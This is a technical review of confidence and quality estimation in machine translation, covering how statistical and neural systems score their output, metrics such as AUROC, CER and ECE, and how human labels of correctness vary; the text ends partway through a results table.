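# Confidence estimation in machine translation, from statistical to neural systems

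## What confidence estimation is, and how statistical and neural translation systems score their output

Confidence estimation in machine translation is the task of predicting whether a system's output is correct without a reference translation, meaning a trusted human translation, to compare it with. The output may be a whole sentence or a single word, and the prediction helps readers decide which sentences or words to distrust. Fluency is a poor guide because a wrong translation can still read well. Raybaud, Langlois and Smaïli (2011), in *"This sentence is wrong." Detecting errors in machine-translated sentences*, mention the French word *vol*, which can mean "flight" or "theft". A system that writes "theft" in a passage about a plane may still produce a well-formed English sentence, and a reader who doesn't know French can't check it against the original.

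Bach, Huang and Al-Onaizan (2011) point out in *Goodness* that post-editors, who correct machine output, want to find the faulty sentences quickly. Raybaud and colleagues add people who only want the gist of a foreign text and might otherwise trust the translation too much. Programs can also use confidence estimates. In *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Ueffing and Ney (2007) list interactive tools that suggest text to a human translator, and combinations of several translation systems, which can discard doubtful candidates before choosing one.

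The easiest evidence to obtain about a translation is the score the system already computes to choose its output. Gandrabur and Foster (2003), in *Confidence Estimation for Translation Prediction*, call this the native probability. Statistical and neural systems compute it in quite different ways, which affects how a confidence estimator can use it.

### The score of a phrase-based statistical system

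Statistical machine translation (SMT), the leading approach before neural networks, combines several models estimated separately from text. A phrase-based SMT system holds a large table of phrase pairs extracted from parallel text (texts alongside their translations). A phrase here is any run of words, even if it isn't a grammatical unit. To translate a sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, replaces each with a target phrase from the table, and searches for the combination with the highest score. Each candidate translation is called a hypothesis.

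Ueffing and Ney give the score for the simple case in which the phrases keep their order. Take a source sentence f and a hypothesis e with words e₁, e₂ and so on, built from phrase pairs (Fₖ, Eₖ), where Fₖ is the source phrase and Eₖ its translation. Then:

score(e, f) = ∏ᵢ [ c₁ · p(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₂, eᵢ₋₁)^λ₁ ] × ∏ₖ [ c₂ · p(Fₖ | Eₖ)^λ₂ · p(Eₖ | Fₖ)^λ₃ · w(Fₖ | Eₖ)^λ₄ · w(Eₖ | Fₖ)^λ₅ ]

The first product runs over the words of the hypothesis and contains the language model, which gives the probability of each word given the previous two and so favours fluent output. The second product runs over the phrase pairs. It contains the phrase table's probabilities and the probabilities w, which are products of word translation probabilities inside the phrase, both in each direction. The constants c₁ and c₂ apply a fixed penalty for every word and every phrase, and the exponents λ₁ to λ₅ set the weight of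 each model. Developers tune the exponents and constants together so that the system's translations of a development set score well on a measure such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

The resulting score multiplies p(F | E) by p(E | F), each raised to a power chosen for translation quality, and includes two constants. It is not a probability, because the scores of all possible translations of a sentence do not add up to one. This does not affect the search, since dividing every score by the same number would not change which translation scores highest. For confidence estimation, however, a score is informative only when compared with the scores of other hypotheses for the same source sentence. A score of 10⁻¹² may belong to a good translation of a long sentence or a bad translation of a short one.

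One remedy is to divide each score by the total over the hypotheses that the search kept, either in an N-best list (the N highest-scoring hypotheses) or in a word graph (a compact network whose paths are the hypotheses). But the resulting shares depend on the absolute size of the exponents, which the search does not need to determine. If the search keeps two hypotheses with scores of 0.02 and 0.01, their shares are 67% and 33%. Doubling all the exponents and squaring the constants squares both scores, which changes the shares to 80% and 20%. Halving the exponents and taking the square root of the constants gives 59% and 41%. All three settings produce the same translation but imply different degrees of confidence in it. Ueffing and Ney therefore added a global exponent and tuned it for confidence estimation on separate data.

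The score also does not divide naturally among words, because the phrase table rates each phrase pair as a unit. In the word graphs that Ueffing and Ney used, the first word of each target phrase carries the phrase's whole translation score and the remaining words carry a factor of 1, so these numbers cannot be read as confidence in individual words. However, an SMT search produces many scored alternatives. The standard word-level measure, the word posterior probability, is the share of probability held by the alternatives that contain the word.

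### The score of a neural system

Neural machine translation (NMT) replaces the collection of models with one network, which writes the translation from left to right. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey of the field, gives the factorisation that these systems share. For a source sentence x and a translation y with tokens y₁ to y_J:

P(y | x) = ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

At each step the network computes a number z(v) for every token v in its vocabulary and passes these numbers through a softmax function, which turns them into probabilities: P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)), where u runs over the vocabulary. The system picks a token, feeds it back in as context for the next step, and stops when it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. Tokens are often pieces of words, in which case a word's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. Large language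 models that translate token by token work the same way, with the source sentence and any instructions as part of the context.

Because the softmax divides by the sum over the vocabulary, every token gets a proper probability, on the same scale from 0 to 1 in every sentence. Researchers no longer have to collect alternative translations and fix an arbitrary exponent to make the scores interpretable, as they did in SMT.

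However, a token's probability measures how likely it is to come next, given the source and the tokens already written, not whether the translation is correct. After a wrong word, a continuation that fits the wrong word can have a high probability. Multiplying the token probabilities also penalises long sentences. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a sentence probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, although the individual tokens are equally probable in both. Taking the average log probability per token removes most of that effect. It is harder to correct for the fact that a source sentence usually has several good translations, which must share a total probability of one, so a good translation can have a low probability.

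Unlike SMT scores, NMT scores have the form of probabilities, but normalisation does not guarantee that they are accurate. Stahlberg calls the model's probabilities the "obvious candidate" for a confidence score, but reports disagreement in the literature about how well they fit the true distribution. If they fit badly, Stahlberg argues, good translations may still get high scores, but the distributions are not a reliable source of word-level confidence.

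### Confidence, uncertainty and quality

The literature does not always distinguish between confidence, uncertainty and quality estimation. Confidence concerns a single output. Raybaud and colleagues define a variable C that equals 1 if the translation T of a source sentence S is correct and 0 if it is not. They estimate P(C = 1 | S, T), or the corresponding probability for a single word of T. Since it is impossible to estimate this directly for every possible sentence pair, they describe each pair by numerical features, such as its length or language model score, and train a classifier on examples whose correctness is known.

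Uncertainty depends on how a system spreads probability over all the outputs it might give. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one output has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. Raybaud and colleagues note that the French sentence *Ces mots sont presque synonymes* can be correctly translated as either "These words are almost synonyms" or "These words have close meanings". If a system gives each translation a probability of 0.5, its uncertainty is one bit, but the proper confidence is 1 because both are correct. A system that puts nearly all its probability on "theft" in a passage about a plane has almost no uncertainty but is wrong. Uncertainty can serve as evidence about correctness, but it is misleading when the alternatives are equally good or when the system gives a wrong output a high probability.

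Quality estimation is the later and broader term for scoring a translation without a reference, whichever system produced it. The score can be a probability, but it can also predict a human grade, the amount of editing a sentence will need, or the BLEU score it would get if a reference existed. Raybaud and colleagues treat predicting such scores as a separate problem, and fit a function to known quality scores by minimising the squared error. They also use a cut-off to turn grades into correct or incorrect labels. Their human judges graded sentences from 1 to 5, and they counted a grade of 3 or more as correct because a reader could still get the right meaning in reasonable time.

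### Discrimination and calibration

A confidence score can be good in two respects. It discriminates well if correct items tend to score above incorrect ones. It is well calibrated if the scores match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the words with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A made-up five-word translation shows how the usual measures capture each property.

| Word | Confidence | Correct? | Confidence after halving |
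|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8 | yes | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7 | no | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.3 | no | 0.15 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gandrabur and Foster, who call it IROC, build the curve by moving a threshold through the range of scores. At each threshold they record the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of correct items at or above the threshold, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of incorrect items below it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The example has three correct words and two incorrect ones, which makes six pairs. The correct word scores higher in all but one of them, word 4 (0.6) against word 3 (0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6,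 or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

The confidence error rate (CER) is the share of items that a program tags wrongly when it tags those scoring at or above a chosen threshold as correct and the rest as incorrect. With a threshold of 0.5, the program accepts the first four words and rejects the fifth. Its only mistake is accepting word 3, so the CER is 20%. This figure should be compared with the baseline of tagging every word as correct, which would give an error rate of 40%.

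That baseline varies with translation quality, which makes the CER hard to compare across systems and languages. Ueffing and Ney used technical manuals to test a confidence measure computed from a phrase table. Its CER was 16.4% for Spanish to English and 30.6% for French to English, mainly because the translations from Spanish contained fewer errors, with a baseline of 19.2% against 42.2%. The measure was only slightly better at separating correct words from incorrect ones for Spanish, with an AUROC of 0.770 against 0.744.

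Raybaud and colleagues show that the CER can rank a useless measure above an informative one. If 15% of a system's words are wrong, a measure that gives every word a confidence of 1 has an error rate of 15% but provides no information about which words are wrong. A stricter measure that gives 0 to every wrong word and to 20% of the right ones has an error rate of 0.20 × 0.85, or 17%, even though every word it accepts is correct. AUROC ranks the stricter measure higher, with a score of 0.9 against 0.5.

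Neither AUROC nor CER measures calibration. In the five-word example, the mean confidence is 0.66 and the accuracy is 0.60 (three words out of five), so the scores are slightly too high on average. Halving every score keeps the words in the same order, so the AUROC is still 5/6, but the mean confidence falls to 0.33, well below the accuracy. At the old threshold of 0.5, the program would reject all five words and the CER would rise to 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would bring the CER back to 20%, but the scores would still be too low on average.

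Comparing two averages is too crude a test, since scores that are too high in one range can cancel scores that are too low in another. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the items into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b, n(b) is the number of items in a bin, and N is the total number of items. With five bins of width 0.2, words 1 and 2 share a bin (mean confidence 0.85, accuracy 1), words 3 and 4 share another (mean confidence 0.65, accuracy 0.5), and word 5 has its own (confidence 0.3, accuracy 0). The gaps are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, and the ECE is 0.18. Halving the scores raises the ECE to 0.33. The value also depends on the bins. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, the original scores have an ECE of 0.06. Two ECE values are comparable only if they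 use the same binning, and a serious test needs far more than five words.

Raybaud and colleagues used almost the same calculation to correct bias in the estimated probabilities. They split the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins, measured on separate data how far the estimates in each bin were above or below the observed correctness, and subtracted the difference from later estimates. They also explained why such bias generally does little damage to classification. If the bias is uniform, changing the threshold cancels it, and even if it is not, correct items generally still score above incorrect ones.

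A low ECE is not enough either. Giving all five words a confidence of 0.6 would produce an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate correct words from wrong ones. Which property matters more depends on the use. A post-editor with time to check a tenth of the sentences needs only a good ranking. Gandrabur and Foster's program, which suggests text to a translator who is typing, also needs calibrated probabilities, because whether to show a suggestion depends on the time a correct one saves and the time a wrong one wastes. If, say, a correct suggestion saves two seconds and a wrong one wastes one second, showing a suggestion saves time on average when its chance of being right is more than one in three. A program that underestimated a true probability of 0.5 as 0.25 would withhold a suggestion that would save half a second on average.

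### From speech recognition to neural translation

Confidence estimation came to translation from speech recognition, where developers had used it mostly to spot keywords and to reject words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition* (Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues, 1997) defined the confidence in a recognised word as the probability that the word is correct, given a set of observations about it. The researchers fed 13 features of each word into a small neural network and tested it on about 2,400 words of recorded telephone conversation, of which the recogniser had got only 51% right. Tagging every word as correct would have mislabelled 48.9% of them (the CER), and the network reduced this to 27.7%. They also plotted the network's estimates against observed frequencies and found that the two closely matched, which was effectively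 a test of calibration. The best single feature was the share of probability held by the hypotheses in the N-best list that contained the word. Translation researchers later adopted this idea as the word posterior probability.

Words are easier to mark as correct in speech recognition than in translation, where a sentence has many acceptable wordings and no timing to align them by. A recording has one right transcript and a time axis, so Weintraub and colleagues could count a word as correct if the same word appeared in the transcript and the two overlapped in time by more than half.

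Researchers had tried to measure translation quality without reference translations before confidence estimation was applied to statistical machine translation (SMT). Quirk (2004) mentions measures from 1999 that people trained by hand and had to retune for every new subject area. According to Ueffing and Ney, Gandrabur and Foster did the first work on confidence estimation for SMT in 2003. Gandrabur and Foster described the method as common in speech recognition and "virtually unknown" elsewhere in language processing, and applied it to suggestions of up to four words in a translator's typing tool. Later that year, in *Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation*, Ueffing, Macherey and Ney (2003) extended it to every word of a complete translation, explicitly transferring word posterior probabilities from speech recognition.

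A 2003 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University brought these lines of work together, and *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) reported its results. The workshop team studied both words and sentences but concentrated on sentences. Quirk gave two reasons for this focus: one badly translated word does not necessarily indicate a bad translation, and word-level scores are hard to build into most translation systems because those systems operate on whole sentences. Work on words continued, and Ueffing and Ney published their long comparison of word-level measures in 2007.

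The name changed gradually from "confidence estimation" to "quality estimation". *Confidence Measures*, an online survey of the literature, notes that researchers had recently begun to use the new term for a system's assessment of its own output, and Specia (2012), in *Estimating machine translation quality*, still gave the old one as an alternative. But the new term accompanied a new approach, in which a separate program learns to predict quality scores from examples of source sentences and their translations. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions on common data, introduced a quality estimation task in 2012. *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012) reports entries from 11 teams. That task covered only sentences, and WMT added words the next year (*Shared Task: Quality Estimation*,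 2013). By 2018 the competition also covered phrases and whole documents, and its translations came from both statistical and neural systems (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2018, *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*).

In the 2019 survey, Stahlberg wrote that confidence estimation in the older sense had received "almost no attention since the advent of neural machine translation", whereas quality estimation was popular and its competitions were well attended. The only exceptions Stahlberg knew of were two works by Rikters, one of them with Fishel, which tried to derive word-level confidence from attention, the weights with which a network draws on different source words as it produces each target word. *Confidence through Attention* (2017) belongs to this line of work. Since the survey, researchers have returned to confidence estimation, first for dedicated translation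 networks and then for large language models that translate.

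## What counts as a correct translation

To test a confidence score, researchers need labels that show which words or sentences a system translated correctly. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, starts from the problem that a sentence usually has many correct translations, and nobody knows them all. Researchers have therefore used indirect evidence of correctness, such as matches with a reference translation, an editor's corrections, grades and marked errors. These methods often produce conflicting labels for the same translation, so the measured quality of a confidence score depends partly on which method is used.

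### Labels from reference translations

In the statistical period, researchers mostly labelled words automatically. Ueffing and Ney took two labelling rules from standard error measures, the word error rate (WER) and the position-independent error rate (PER). For WER labels, a program finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the translation into the reference. A word is correct if the resulting alignment pairs it with the same word in the reference. For PER labels, a word is correct if it occurs anywhere in the reference, but a word that appears twice in the translation must also appear twice in the reference for both copies to count.

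When a sentence has several references, the program can either use only the nearest one (the one with the fewest differences from the translation) or pool all the references and accept a word that matches any of them.

Suppose a system produces "tomorrow the board will meet in town", and two human translators wrote "the committee will meet in town tomorrow" and "the board holds a session downtown tomorrow". The first reference is closer to the system's output under both rules.

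| Rule | Words labelled wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| WER, nearest reference | tomorrow, board | 5 of 7 |
| WER, pooled references | tomorrow | 6 of 7 |
| PER, nearest reference | board | 6 of 7 |
| PER, pooled references | none | 7 of 7 |

The translation is acceptable, so the stricter rules are wrong here. But the most lenient rule would also accept every word of the nonsensical "town board the committee meet tomorrow". None of the four rules penalises omissions, because a missing word cannot get a label.

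Ueffing and Ney applied all four rules to a test set of 1,073 sentences from European Parliament speeches, translated from Spanish into English, with two references each. The share of words counted as correct was 69.8% under WER with the nearest reference, 76.5% under both WER with pooled references and PER with the nearest reference, and 81.5% under PER with pooled references. The error rate for the same output therefore ranged from 18.5% to 30.2%, depending on the rule.

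The best confidence measure also changed with the rule. Ueffing and Ney compared several versions of the word posterior probability. With WER labels and the nearest reference, a measure that aligns the alternative translations with the output had an AUROC of 0.754, against 0.714 for one that only counts how often the word occurs. With PER labels, the counting measure did better, at 0.783 against 0.742. Unsurprisingly, each measure did best on the labels that share its definition of a match. On the same translations, the AUROC of the counting measure rose from 0.714 under the strictest rule to 0.806 under the most lenient. Ueffing and Ney concluded that the performance of confidence measures "depends heavily" on how the labels define an error.

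### Human judgments of whole sentences

Researchers can also use these error measures to label whole sentences by setting a limit on the error rate. But measures that work well on long texts are unreliable for single sentences. Kulesza and Shieber, in *A Learning Approach to Improving Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, cite a correlation of 0.96 between BLEU and human judgments averaged over 500 sentences. They tested single-sentence scores on 633 translations from Chinese that people had graded at the 2003 Johns Hopkins workshop, and found correlations with the human grades of 0.25 for BLEU, 0.28 for PER and 0.29 for WER. A classifier they trained to tell human translations from machine ones reached 0.38. The human judges' grades had a correlation of only 0.46 with one another.

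In *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure* (2004), Quirk tested whether a few human judgments were more useful than many automatic labels. The translation system, Microsoft's MSR-MT, was a hybrid rather than purely statistical. It parsed each sentence into a structure of predicates and arguments, looked up matching pieces in a database learned from parallel text, and combined them into a translation. It did not assign probabilities to its translations, so Quirk used other features, such as sentence length, whether the parser could analyse the whole sentence, and how much of the sentence also occurred in the training text.

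Six annotators graded the translations of 500 Spanish sentences from technical documents on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). They agreed fairly well, with 71% of the 3,000 grades within half a point of the sentence's mean and 95% within one point. Quirk counted a sentence as good if its mean grade was at least 3, and used 350 sentences for training and 150 for testing. For comparison, Quirk labelled another 15,000 sentences automatically by their WER against a reference, counting those below the 5th percentile as good in one version and those below the 30th in the other. The AUROC of the resulting classifiers was as follows.

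| Training data | Linear regression | Support vector machine | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 sentences, human grades | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 350 sentences, WER below 5th percentile | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 350 sentences, WER below 30th percentile | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 15,000 sentences, WER below 5th percentile | 0.78 | too slow to train | 0.70 |
| 15,000 sentences, WER below 30th percentile | 0.66 | too slow to train | 0.61 |

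In the rows with 350 sentences, only the labels differ, and replacing human grades with WER labels lowered the AUROC of linear regression by 0.07 to 0.09. Using more than forty times as much automatically labelled data did not make up the loss. Every type of classifier did best with human grades. The perceptron trained on them (0.77) was slightly behind the best linear regression trained on automatic labels (0.78), but a difference that small means little with only 150 test sentences. The classifiers trained on human grades also had an advantage because the test labels came from the same six people. This is fair if the aim is to predict human judgment, but the advantage would not carry over to a test with WER labels.

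Later researchers reached similar conclusions about neural systems. In *Data Troubles in Sentence Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Chelba, Kazawa and colleagues (2020) tried to derive labels from edit distance and found that the labels matched direct human judgments very poorly. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, a study of translations by large language models, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) also warn that word labels computed from edit distance do not reliably match human ones.

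### Corrections, grades and marked errors

For neural systems, researchers have relied more on people, often by having an editor correct the translation. The usual sentence score is the human translation error rate (HTER), the number of edits divided by the length of the corrected sentence. *OpenKiwi* (2019), a paper on a quality estimation toolkit, gives an example with four insertions, one deletion and three replacements in a corrected sentence of 12 words, for an HTER of 8/12, or 66.7%. For word labels, a program tags each translated word OK if the editor kept it and BAD if the editor deleted or replaced it. It also tags the gaps between words, marking a gap BAD if the editor inserted something there. Omissions therefore count as errors, unlike under the WER and PER rules.

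A corrected translation serves as a reference written for one particular output. If an editor accepts "tomorrow the board will meet in town" and leaves it unchanged, all seven words are labelled OK. But an edited word is not always a mistake. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) notes that fixing one error may require changes to several related words. Editors also rephrase sentences that were already correct.

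In direct assessment, people grade the translation instead of correcting it. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) has both kinds of label for 11 language pairs. Professional translators gave each sentence at least three grades from 0 to 100, with scores above 90 for perfect translations and 30 to 50 for those with major mistakes. If the grades differed by more than 30 points, new grades from other translators replaced the most divergent ones until the grades converged, so the published grades show less disagreement than the original ones.

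If the two kinds of label measured the same thing, their correlation would be close to −1, since a good translation has a high grade and a low HTER. The actual correlation ranged from −0.76 for Romanian to English to −0.14 for English to Japanese. Two translations from English into Chinese show why. In a sentence about a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing the rusted bars, the system translated "bars" as the kind that serve drinks. The error ruins the meaning, and the sentence got a grade of 33, but its HTER was only 0.33 because the correction was short. Another sentence, about two fighters who battled to a standstill, was translated stiffly and literally but kept its meaning. It got a grade of 73, yet the editor rewrote it so thoroughly that the HTER was 1.00. A confidence score that predicted editing effort perfectly would rank these two sentences in the wrong order for a reader who only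 cares about the meaning.

In more recent evaluations, annotators mark the errors directly. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they highlight each faulty stretch of text, called an error span, and give it a category and a severity. A formula then computes the sentence score, weighting a major error at 5, a minor one at 1 and a punctuation error at 0.1. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, annotators mark spans as minor or major, without categories, and enter the overall score themselves. Both methods separate errors from matters of taste better than edits do, if annotators agree on what an error is.

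### How far annotators agree

Chelba and colleagues at Google showed in 2020 that whether a translation counts as correct depends heavily on who labels it. They took English sentences from web pages that people had asked Google Translate to translate, and had the same translations labeled by two groups: native speakers of the target language who also knew English, and professional translators. Annotators were told to label a translation "good" only if it was perfect and "needs work" otherwise. Each group gave five labels per sentence, and the majority label was used.

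| Translation from English into | Good, non-experts | Good, professionals | Agreement, non-experts | Agreement, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 98% | 57% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 89% | 61% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| French | 89% | 44% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Romanian | 61% | 26% | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All are below 0.667, a common minimum for reliable data. Alpha can look especially bad when nearly all labels are the same. A single non-expert accepted about 88% of the German translations, and two people who each accepted 88% at random would agree on 79% of them, which leaves little room to do better than chance.

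Chelba and colleagues then trained confidence estimators for English to Spanish on each set of labels. With the non-experts' labels, their basic model found 57% of the good translations at 95% precision. With the professionals' labels, it found only 25%, even with the required precision lowered to 90%. Part of this drop occurred because the professionals judged only 59% of the translations good, compared with 89% for the non-experts, which made high precision harder to reach. For German, the non-experts judged 98% of the translations good, which made confidence estimation seem almost pointless, but the professionals rejected 43% of the same translations. Chelba and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose annotators whose standards match those of the eventual users.

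Professionals also disagree with one another. In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 42 professional editors correct a neural system's translations from English into Italian and Dutch. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) then compared six editors per language who had corrected the same text without possible errors being highlighted. The share of tokens each editor changed ranged from 6% to 22% in Italian and from 7% to 34% in Dutch. One sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the system produced the Italian for "have to make an extra jump". One editor used an Italian idiom about somersaults that means the same as the English one. Another reworded everything except "why" and "to install Google Maps", so most of the words counted as wrong.

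These differences affect how well a confidence score appears to perform. Sarti and colleagues used average precision, which summarises the share of flagged words that are really wrong across all possible thresholds. A random score's average precision equals the share of wrong words. On the Italian text, one uncertainty score computed from the translation system had an average precision of 0.12 with labels from the editor who changed least, compared with 0.06 for a random score. With labels from the editor who changed most, it had 0.31, compared with 0.22 for a random score. The second result is higher, but it is only 1.4 times the random level, while the first is twice the random level.

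The ranking of scores was broadly stable across datasets, so such tests have some value even when annotators disagree. But with labels from only one editor, the confidence intervals of the best scores largely overlapped, and a different editor could have changed their order. When Sarti and colleagues instead counted how many of the six editors had changed each word, the counts correlated more strongly with the scores as they added editors. They recommend using several sets of labels for every test.

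People still disagree when they are asked to mark errors. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of MQM annotation of the same translations. They measured agreement with F1, where 1 means that two annotators marked the same things. Agreement on error spans was 0.51, even though an overlap of a single character counted as a match. It was 0.45 on major errors, 0.33 on minor ones, and 0.10 on which segments contained no error. The last figure is low partly because many segments run to several paragraphs, which gives annotators many chances to find a small flaw. Almaghout and colleagues point out that minor errors matter more as systems improve, because comparisons between good systems increasingly depend on them.

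The annotation procedure also affects how many errors people find. Almaghout and colleagues cite a study by Zouhar and others in which annotators marked 1.6 error spans per segment when an AI system suggested candidates, but only 0.5 without help. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), reviewing existing annotations increased agreement between separate groups of annotators, which the researchers take as a sign of better labels. But the researchers had also planted artificial errors among the annotations, and annotators kept more of these than expected. One English–German annotator kept 78.8%. Suggestions can therefore help people notice real errors but also lead them to accept false ones.

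### Why early and recent figures cannot be compared directly

Ueffing and Ney's results are hard to compare with those for current systems. Their labels came from matches with reference translations, while recent ones mostly come from edits or error spans. Errors have also become much rarer. In the statistical systems that Ueffing and Ney tested, between 18.5% and about half of the output words were wrong, depending on the system, the language pair and the labelling rule. Sarti and colleagues report that in translations by Aya23, a large language model, from the 2024 WMT competition, human annotators marked only about 5% of the tokens as errors. The figure for English to Japanese was 2%.

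Like the confidence error rate (CER), F1 depends on how common errors are. It combines precision, the share of flagged words that are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong words that the program flags. Suppose a program always flags 70% of the wrong words and 20% of the correct ones. In 1,000 words, the results would be as follows.

| | 30% of words wrong | 5% of words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words flagged | 210 of 300 | 35 of 50 |
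| Correct words flagged | 140 of 700 | 190 of 950 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| CER | 23% | 20.5% |
| CER if the program flags nothing | 30% | 5% |

F1 falls by more than half, and, measured by CER, the program goes from useful to four times worse than no program. Flagging words lowers the CER only if more than half of the flags are right. When 30% of the words are wrong, the program must therefore flag wrong words at more than 2.3 times the rate of correct ones (0.7/0.3). When 5% are wrong, the ratio must exceed 19 (0.95/0.05). A score that greatly reduced the CER for a statistical system could fail to reduce it for a modern one and still help an editor decide where to look first.

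The same effect appears in real data. Sarti and colleagues found that the entropy of the system's next-token probabilities had an average precision of 0.46 on translations in which editors had changed 34% of the tokens, and 0.10 on the Aya23 translations. The random levels were 0.34 and 0.05, so the lower result was further above chance in relative terms. Entropy did not necessarily work better for Aya23, because the datasets also differ in their languages, texts and type of label. Marashian and colleagues report average F1 values of only 0.10 to 0.17 for several confidence scores on translations by the language models Aya23 and Llama 3, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random labels. They attribute the low values partly to the high quality of the translations.

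In principle, AUROC avoids this problem because it compares wrong words with correct ones regardless of how many there are of each. Marashian and colleagues found average values between 0.53 and 0.62, well below most of Ueffing and Ney's. The rarity of errors alone cannot explain that gap, but rarity combined with unreliable labels might explain some of it. Suppose a score has a true AUROC of 0.80, and an annotator marks 20 correct words in every 1,000 as errors. If the annotator also marks 280 real errors, the measured AUROC is about 0.78. If there are only 30 real errors, two fifths of the marked words are actually correct, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.68. *Experts, Errors, and Context* raised the same concern about human evaluation in general, warning that noise in the ratings could hide differences between good translations.

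A fairer comparison would use the same source sentences and the same kind of label for both types of system. The 2018 WMT competition came close, using statistical and neural translations of the same texts, with labels based on human corrections. But Specia and colleagues removed most of the sentences that editors had left unchanged, because good translations would otherwise have dominated the data. This left a higher proportion of errors to learn from, but the filtered set can't be used to measure how often either kind of system was wrong.

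## Does the system's own probability separate good output from bad?

A translation system already computes a probability for its output, so any more elaborate confidence estimator has to beat that probability. Gandrabur and Foster (2003) tested it with statistical models, and Knowles and Koehn (2018), in *Lightweight Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Neural Interactive Translation Prediction*, tested it in nearly the same way with neural ones. Both studied tools that suggest the next words to a translator who is typing.

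### Suggesting the next words

In Gandrabur and Foster's tool, a model takes the source sentence and the text typed so far, and searches for the most probable next one to four words. They tested three statistical models on Hansard, the English–French records of parliamentary debates. Maxent1 and Maxent2 directly estimate the probability of the next word given the source and the typed text. Maxent2 has extra parameters that make it less likely to repeat earlier suggestions. Bayes, the third, multiplies the probability from a language model by the probability of the source sentence given the translation, which comes from a separately trained model. It was not trained to tell the right next word from the wrong ones (discriminative training), and its probabilities are much less accurate than the other two models'.

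For each model, Gandrabur and Foster trained small neural networks to estimate the chance that a suggestion is correct. The networks used about twenty features. Some, such as average word frequency, describe how difficult the source text is, and some, such as the number of possible translations per word, describe how difficult it is to translate. Others describe the search, including the native probability and the share of probability that the best hypothesis holds among the top five. One type of network had a hidden layer of 20 units, and the other had none, so it could only combine the features in a weighted sum. The data contained 1.3 million suggestions of each length, with 900,000 of them used for training. The AUROC for suggestions of one to four words was as follows.

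| Model | Native probability | Network without hidden layer | Network with hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.868 |
| Maxent1 | 0.858 | 0.840 | 0.864 |
| Maxent2 | 0.860 | 0.835 | 0.864 |

The native probability was the best single feature. Adding the other features helped the Bayes model a lot but raised the AUROC of Maxent2 by only 0.004. The simpler network ranked the Maxent suggestions worse than the native probability did, even though that probability was one of its inputs.

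These figures mix suggestions of different lengths, which makes it easier to separate good suggestions from bad. Maxent2 got 45% of its one-word suggestions right but only 8% of its four-word ones, so length alone identifies many of the bad suggestions. On one-word suggestions, Maxent2's native probability had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.799 for the better network.

Probabilities that rank one model's output well may not be comparable with another model's. Gandrabur and Foster chose between suggestions from Bayes and Maxent2 by taking the one with the higher native probability. This gave the right words 17.5% of the time, worse than using Maxent2 alone (22.2%). Choosing by the networks' estimates raised the figure to 23.9%, and a perfect choice would have reached 27.8%. In a simulation of a translator at work, the networks also raised the typing time saved with Maxent2 from 17.4% to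 19.3%. They had hardly improved the ranking, so this gain probably came from better calibration, which matters for a tool that weighs time saved against time wasted.

Knowles and Koehn used four neural systems from the University of Edinburgh, which translate between English and German and between English and Czech. They simulated the translator with a reference translation. At each step the system suggests one token, which counts as right if it matches the next token of the reference. The system then continues from the reference token, even if its suggestion was wrong. The systems were right between 56% and 63% of the time.

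The researchers compared a threshold on the suggested token's probability with a logistic regression classifier. The classifier used that probability and six other features, such as whether the previous suggestion was right and what probability the system had given to the word the translator typed. The table gives F1 for the wrong tokens and the product of that score and F1 for the right tokens, both as percentages. The product penalises a program that flags nearly everything.

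| Direction | F1 on wrong tokens, threshold | F1 on wrong tokens, classifier | Product, threshold | Product, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 69.6 | 68.8 | 51.2 | 53.5 |
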